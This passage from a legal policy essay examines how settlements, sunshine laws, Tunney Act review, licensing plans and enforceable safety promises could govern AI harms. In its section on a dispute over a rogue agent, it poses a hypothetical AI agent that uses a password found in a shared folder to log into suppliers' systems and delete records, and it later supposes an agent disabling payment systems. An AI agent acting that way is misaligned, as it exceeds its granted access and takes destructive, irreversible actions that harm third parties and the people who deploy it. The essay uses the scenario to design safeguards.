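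A settlement covering agents would need different terms, because most of Meta's rules protect a teenager from using a product too much, whereas the victim of a rogue agent may be a company that never dealt with OpenAI. Useful promises might cover testing before release, limits on what an agent can do without a person's approval, records of its actions, and a deadline for reporting incidents to the states. The auditor would be the most valuable part to copy. OpenAI's safety committee can already stop a release, but an auditor chosen jointly with the states could tell the states whether the committee had received accurate information.

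As in social media, a clause tied to competitors is tempting because a developer may be willing to test a model for three more months if its competitors have to do the same. But the clause would reward the states for extending one developer's preferred tests to everyone, and a large developer could prefer tests that small ones can't afford. The clause would also need a workable definition of equivalent duties for companies whose models differ in ability and use.

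Conduct terms last only as long as there is a company to carry them out. Character.AI, which settled with five families (see the previous section), has since entered bankruptcy. According to the Tennessee Attorney General, a coalition of attorneys general intervened over the personal data the company holds, including private conversations and users' disclosures about their mental health. The states can ask the bankruptcy court to protect every child's conversations, while a family that settled confidentially could do little to protect another child's.

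## Proposals for making settlements answer to the public

State attorneys general take part in few AI disputes, and most settlements and licences involve no public official. Most reform proposals address a single defect. Some would stop the parties from hiding dangers. Others would give outsiders a hearing, set general terms for training data, or make safety promises easier to check.

### Laws against hiding public hazards

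Florida has had a law against some secret settlements since 1990. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard", and it voids any part of a contract that conceals one. The text in the Florida Senate's *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters* (2024) defines a hazard as a device, person, procedure or product that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Anyone substantially affected by the secrecy, including a news organisation, can challenge it. A judge then reads the disputed material in private and releases only what people need to protect themselves.

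Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act seems to have opened few settlements. According to the state Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011), litigants seldom invoked it, did so mostly in product cases such as those over cars, and rarely used it against private settlements. This is probably because challenges usually come from a party to the suit. Once both parties have agreed to keep quiet, nobody who knows about the hazard has a reason to object, and a newspaper can't easily challenge secrecy it doesn't know about.

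Character Technologies' settlement with Megan Garcia shows how uncertain the Act's reach is. Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida, where a judge held in 1992 that the Act was a procedural rule and so did not apply in that court. That reasoning fits the Act's ban on secret court orders better than its clause about contracts, because state law normally decides whether a contract is valid. If Florida law governs Garcia's settlement, a newspaper could ask a state court to void any promise to hide safety information. Character Technologies could reply that the product Garcia sued over is no longer "likely to cause injury", because the company has since barred minors from open-ended chat.

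Critics of the Act say its definition could cover almost any product, since most products have injured somebody. A judge may also have to call a product hazardous before trial, and a jury may then find it safe. A company can also lose a valuable trade secret once a judge releases it. A Florida appeals court nevertheless upheld the Act in 2005. The most important objection for settlements is that companies may refuse to settle, or pay less, if they can't buy silence. The Florida Senate found general agreement that settlements are useful, but none on whether they depend on secrecy.

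More than 30 states considered similar proposals in the years after 1988. Virginia, Arkansas and Washington passed laws, and Texas adopted a court rule. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced federal versions without success. A New York bill against settlements that conceal public hazards was in committee in January 2026, according to Legilist's *Enacts the "sunshine in litigation act" regarding protective orders* (2025).

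A narrower reform would make companies publish their safety promises but let families keep the settlement amount and their children's records private. *Palmer, Mfume push federal settlement transparency*, from Rep. Palmer's office, describes a federal bill that offers a partial model. The bill would require federal agencies to enter their settlements in a searchable public database, and an agency head who kept terms secret would have to notify Congress and publicly explain why. The House passed a similar bill in January 2023. A legislature could require AI developers to register the date, product and conduct terms of each injury settlement in a similar database. Some developers would then promise less, though the law could reduce that risk by barring plaintiffs from using the entries to prove fault.

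If the sums stay hidden, other developers still have to guess what a claim costs. One compromise comes from US medicine, where insurers report each malpractice payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, and the Data Bank releases the figures without names. A similar system would work badly for chatbots at first, because the public could learn a good deal about each family from an average of five payments.

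After the Firestone tyre deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that requires carmakers to report death and injury claims to the federal safety regulator, even if they settle them confidentially. The law has had mixed results. General Motors filed such reports for years while a faulty ignition switch was killing drivers, and in 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the regulator had missed the warning signs. A similar register for injuries involving chatbots or AI agents would need staff who could recognise patterns in the reports.

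### Public comment and the Tunney Act

The Tunney Act of 1974 goes beyond disclosure by giving the public a say in US antitrust settlements before a judge approves them. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust suit through a consent judgment, it must publish the terms, explain their likely effect on competition and describe the alternatives it considered. The public has 60 days to comment, and the department must respond. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the deal. A judge then decides whether the judgment is in the public interest.

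The judge must consider, among other factors, the public benefit of deciding the issues at trial. This is close to Fiss's objection that a settlement deprives the public of a ruling.

A merger case tested the Act. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a rival supplier of business wireless networks, for $14 billion. The parties settled less than two weeks before trial, and HPE agreed to sell a smaller business line and license some of Juniper's network-management software. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what public review achieved.

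After the comments, the parties amended some details but kept the main remedy. For example, they removed a limit on how many Juniper employees the software's licensee could hire and clarified the duties of the trustees who would handle the sale and the licence. Twelve states and the District of Columbia then joined the review and spent almost three months gathering evidence. They showed that HPE had hired lobbyists with connections to the administration, and that the department's leaders had overridden antitrust staff who thought the remedy inadequate.

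The states also found that the negotiators had dropped a promise not to raise prices for 12 months. HPE's chief legal officer understood that officials were worried about setting a precedent. This is evidence that negotiators expect the terms of one settlement to influence the next, even when no court has to follow them.

Judge P. Casey Pitts approved the deal on August 12, 2026. He accepted that blocking the merger would protect competition better, but he had no power to order that in this proceeding. If he refused approval, the department could drop its suit, and the merger would go ahead without conditions. He saw no obvious public benefit in a trial beyond a possible ruling that the merger was illegal. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta described the approval as given "under duress". Some legal experts now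 wonder whether the Act still has any practical effect, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026).

Court review seldom changes the main terms of a settlement. The Capitol Forum's *HPE/Juniper* (2025) calls it "typically a rubber stamp". The best-known exception dates from 1982, when Judge Harold Greene insisted on changes to the agreement that broke up the telephone company AT&T. When another judge rejected a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, an appeals court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge.

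Even so, a state version of the Act would have improved the Meta settlement, which the court entered on the day the parties filed it. TikTok and Snap could have objected to the clause under which states receive more money if competitors accept similar rules. The states would have had to explain which other remedies they had considered. A two-month delay would have been reasonable for rules that cover most American teenagers.

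Judges could also let outsiders comment on class settlements without letting them block payments to the class. That would have allowed small developers and readers to comment on the Anthropic deal. Ordinary licences are harder to open to public comment because no judge approves them. Requiring it for every contract between a newspaper and a developer would delay routine business and reveal prices to competitors.

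### Competing plans for training data

For licences, general rules may therefore work better than case-by-case review. Afiesh describes three options for Congress: declare AI training fair use, require transparency and opt-outs, or let private deals continue without intervention. Other scholars have made proposals that don't fit exactly into any of the three.

Frank Fagan, a law professor at South Texas College of Law Houston, worries that useful material will disappear from the open web. AI-written summaries take visitors away from websites, whose owners may respond by blocking crawlers or putting up paywalls. In 2025 Cloudflare's chief executive said that Google was crawling 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,500 and Anthropic 60,000. Winning on fair use doesn't help a developer that can't get the text. Fagan would offer a standard, non-exclusive licence as a fallback,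 but only if:

1. the material has demonstrable value for training;
2. its owner would rationally withdraw it without payment;
3. voluntary licensing fails because bargaining costs too much or breaks down.

Academic research, government documents and journalism from well-funded outlets would generally not qualify, because their publishers have other reasons to keep producing them, but a specialist forum run by a few people might. This would nearly reverse the present pattern, in which most of the known money goes to large publishers. But somebody would have to decide which sites would really withdraw, and every owner who wants the fee has a reason to threaten to withdraw.

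The law professors Nguyen and Porter reject the fair use defence for AI training and propose "fair licensing" instead. They would let creators opt out, forbid developers from widening a licence unilaterally, and require a way to credit human authors. They think class settlements may be the best way to start such a system, because the parties can design the terms and a judge reviews them.

The Anthropic settlement let authors opt out but created neither a licence nor a system of credit, so it gives little support to the hope that settlements will provide them. The Google Books decision also makes class settlements a poor way to license future training. Crediting authors in each answer an AI model gives would be as hard as tracing the influences on an AI-generated song.

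The plans would treat the same three parties very differently.

| Plan | The New York Times | A small specialist forum | A start-up developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare training fair use | Could sell access, but not permission to train | Could block crawlers, but has no claim to payment for training | Trains free on any text it can lawfully get |
| Transparency and opt-outs | Could opt out and then sell permission | Could opt out, but might find no buyer | Must track opt-outs and disclose its sources |
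| No action | Keeps negotiating its own licences | Rarely gets an offer | Pays market prices or risks a lawsuit |
| Fagan's fallback licence | Probably excluded | Gets a standard fee if it passes the test | Can use the standard licence |
| Fair licensing | Must be paid unless it opts out | Must be paid unless it opts out | Must pay for copyrighted works |

Congress could not adopt all of these proposals at once. Declaring training fair use would remove the legal claim on which fair licensing depends. Fagan's licence could coexist with fair use because it mainly preserves access. Unlike that licence, fair licensing would require payment to well-funded publishers. The two opt-out proposals also differ, since an owner who does nothing allows training and may get no money under a bare opt-out law, but would be paid under fair licensing.

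Transparency is compatible with nearly all the plans, and most need it. Owners can't opt out effectively, and officials can't apply Fagan's test, without knowing what developers use. The EU's required summaries of training data are a partial model. Congress could require similar summaries now and wait for an appellate ruling on chatbot training before deciding who must pay. While it waited, though, the largest companies would keep signing contracts that later rules might have to accommodate.

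### What makes a safety promise checkable

Publishing a safety settlement is not enough, because its promises may still be too vague to enforce. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies, including consumer protection orders, tobacco and opioid settlements, and agreements on police reform. Four of the eight contributors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, so the recommendations come partly from the plaintiffs' side.

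To be checkable, a promise must first set a duty that someone can measure. The e-cigarette company JUUL accepted limits on how much a customer could buy, which an inspector can test by trying to buy more. Thomson Reuters, in a settlement over its people-search product, agreed to "substantially increase" its internal audits, which is harder to check because the parties could disagree about what "substantially" means.

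Someone outside the company then has to check that it complies. Chapman and colleagues recommend an independent monitor who can inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits. They also recommend using auditors who gain nothing by certifying compliance. In the HPE case, if the company fails to complete the promised sale, a trustee may take it over and must then report monthly to the government and the court.

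The monitor also needs data that the company might prefer not to collect. Internal research on harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so some companies have cut back on it. One remedy is to require "holdout" experiments, in which some users keep an older design for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the changes. Comparing the two groups can show long-term effects that a short test would miss. A chatbot settlement would need an exception so that urgent safety fixes reach both groups.

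Promises also need an end date and a penalty. The HPE judgment lasts ten years, and the government then has four more years to act on violations that occurred before it expired. The court can punish violations as contempt. A penalty works only if breaking the promise costs more than keeping it. If skipping a safety test saves $2 million and the monitor catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $4 million.

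Some common remedies seem to accomplish little. Chapman and colleagues leave out mandatory staff training, which has not been shown to change product design, and remedies that rely mainly on users' consent, because people start to ignore repeated requests. They also admit that compliance reports can become formulaic and that police monitors have had uneven results. Their review provides stronger evidence that courts and companies have accepted certain terms than that the terms reduced harm.

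Terms that can be checked may still be the wrong terms. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, quotes the law professor Matthew Lawrence, who called the deal a "Trojan horse" the day after it was announced. He feared it would steer regulation towards industry self-regulation, with no general duty of care, and obstruct new platforms that don't depend on maximising engagement. Meta has an auditor, which partly addresses his concern about self-regulation but not his concern about new platforms.

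Turning the terms into law can also be difficult. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* argues that only a statute can make the oversight permanent and extend it to the whole industry. But a court has blocked Virginia's one-hour limit on social media, and Meta's voluntary limits avoid the First Amendment objections that the Virginia law faced, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Legislators may find it easier to write the auditor and the duty to measure harm into law than the time limits.

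### A dispute over a rogue AI agent

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to clear unpaid invoices. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, logs into three suppliers' systems and deletes records, causing $12 million in losses. The suppliers have no contract with the agent's developer, so they sue the developer for negligence. The law is uncertain, because courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss and may disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

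Outsiders would learn something different depending on whether the developer paid the suppliers confidentially, accepted a public consent judgment in a related suit by a state attorney general, or fought to a verdict.

| Who is learning | Confidential payment | Public consent judgment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers | That a suit existed and ended | Which safeguards the state obtained, but not whether the law required them | What evidence persuaded the jury, and the size of the award |
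| Insurers | The cost, but only if they insured the developer | The penalty, and safeguards they could require of other customers | A public loss figure, though one case is a poor basis for a premium |
| Other victims | Almost nothing | What the state says happened, and which official to contact | Evidence and arguments they can reuse |

Florida's Act would probably not make the confidential deal public, because state courts have held that a public hazard means a danger to health or safety, not a financial loss. If the same agent had deleted a hospital's medication records and injured a patient, the Act might apply. A sunshine law meant to cover agents would therefore have to count serious damage to computer systems as a hazard.

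A verdict can also leave gaps. The jury might find the developer negligent without saying which safeguard would have been enough, and without an appeal the result would set no binding precedent. But a trial can lead to changes in conduct as well as money. New Mexico's attorney general says his state won protections for children at trial that Meta's national settlement omits, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

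The consent judgment would probably do most to prevent a repeat, provided its terms were specific. They might say that:

- the agent may use only passwords that its customer has assigned to it;
- a tester chosen jointly by the state and the developer must run a fixed set of simulated tasks before each release;
- the developer must keep records of the agent's actions for two years and let the tester read them;
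- a failed test delays the release, and each unreported violation costs a fixed sum;
- the duties last five years, with an extension if the tester finds a serious violation in the final year.

Passing a test of a measurable duty can prove less than it seems to. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 independent test tasks without misusing a password. If its true rate of misuse is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.3%. The test is therefore good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. But if customers run the agent a million times a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 incidents daily. To show with the same confidence that misuse happens less than once in a million tasks, the tester would need about three million clean runs. Software can run many of these tests cheaply, but simulated tasks may miss problems that arise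 in real offices, so the tester also needs the records.

### Why settlement fails for rare and very large harms

Negotiated settlements are a poor source of rules for preventing an event such as an AI agent disabling payment systems in several countries, partly because so few settlements would follow from such events. If ten developers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one in any year, it would happen about once a century. Lawyers would have no earlier settlements to copy, and insurers would have no claims to base a premium on.

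The victims also can't negotiate in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Even after the harm, some may not discover their losses for years. The Supreme Court's 1997 asbestos ruling shows how hard it is to settle fairly for people who don't yet know they are victims.

The developer may also be unable to pay. Suppose the disaster would cost $500 billion, the developer could pay at most $50 billion, and the annual chance is one in a thousand. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but a developer that considered only its own liability would not buy it. Neither a verdict nor a settlement can correct this afterwards, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $50 billion.

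Legislators would have to impose the duties before anyone was hurt, specify which systems developers must test and against what standard, and give an official the power to delay a release. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, took a first step by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. But its maximum fine was $1 million per violation, and it did not require developers to show that they could pay for a disaster.

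Nuclear power offers a model for funding compensation. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if damages from an accident exceed it. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps the operators' liability, so Congress would have to decide how to cover larger losses, and critics regard the cap as a subsidy. An AI version would have to set each developer's contribution without decades of accident records, and it would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download.

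Aviation shows how an industry can learn from accidents even when lawsuits end in confidential settlements. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US plane crashes and publishes what it thinks caused them. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to resist the investigation. A similar body for AI could examine near misses as well as disasters, to gather evidence about rare harms before a large one occurs. It would need legal power to obtain a developer's records, and a settlement between the developer and the victims could not remove that power.
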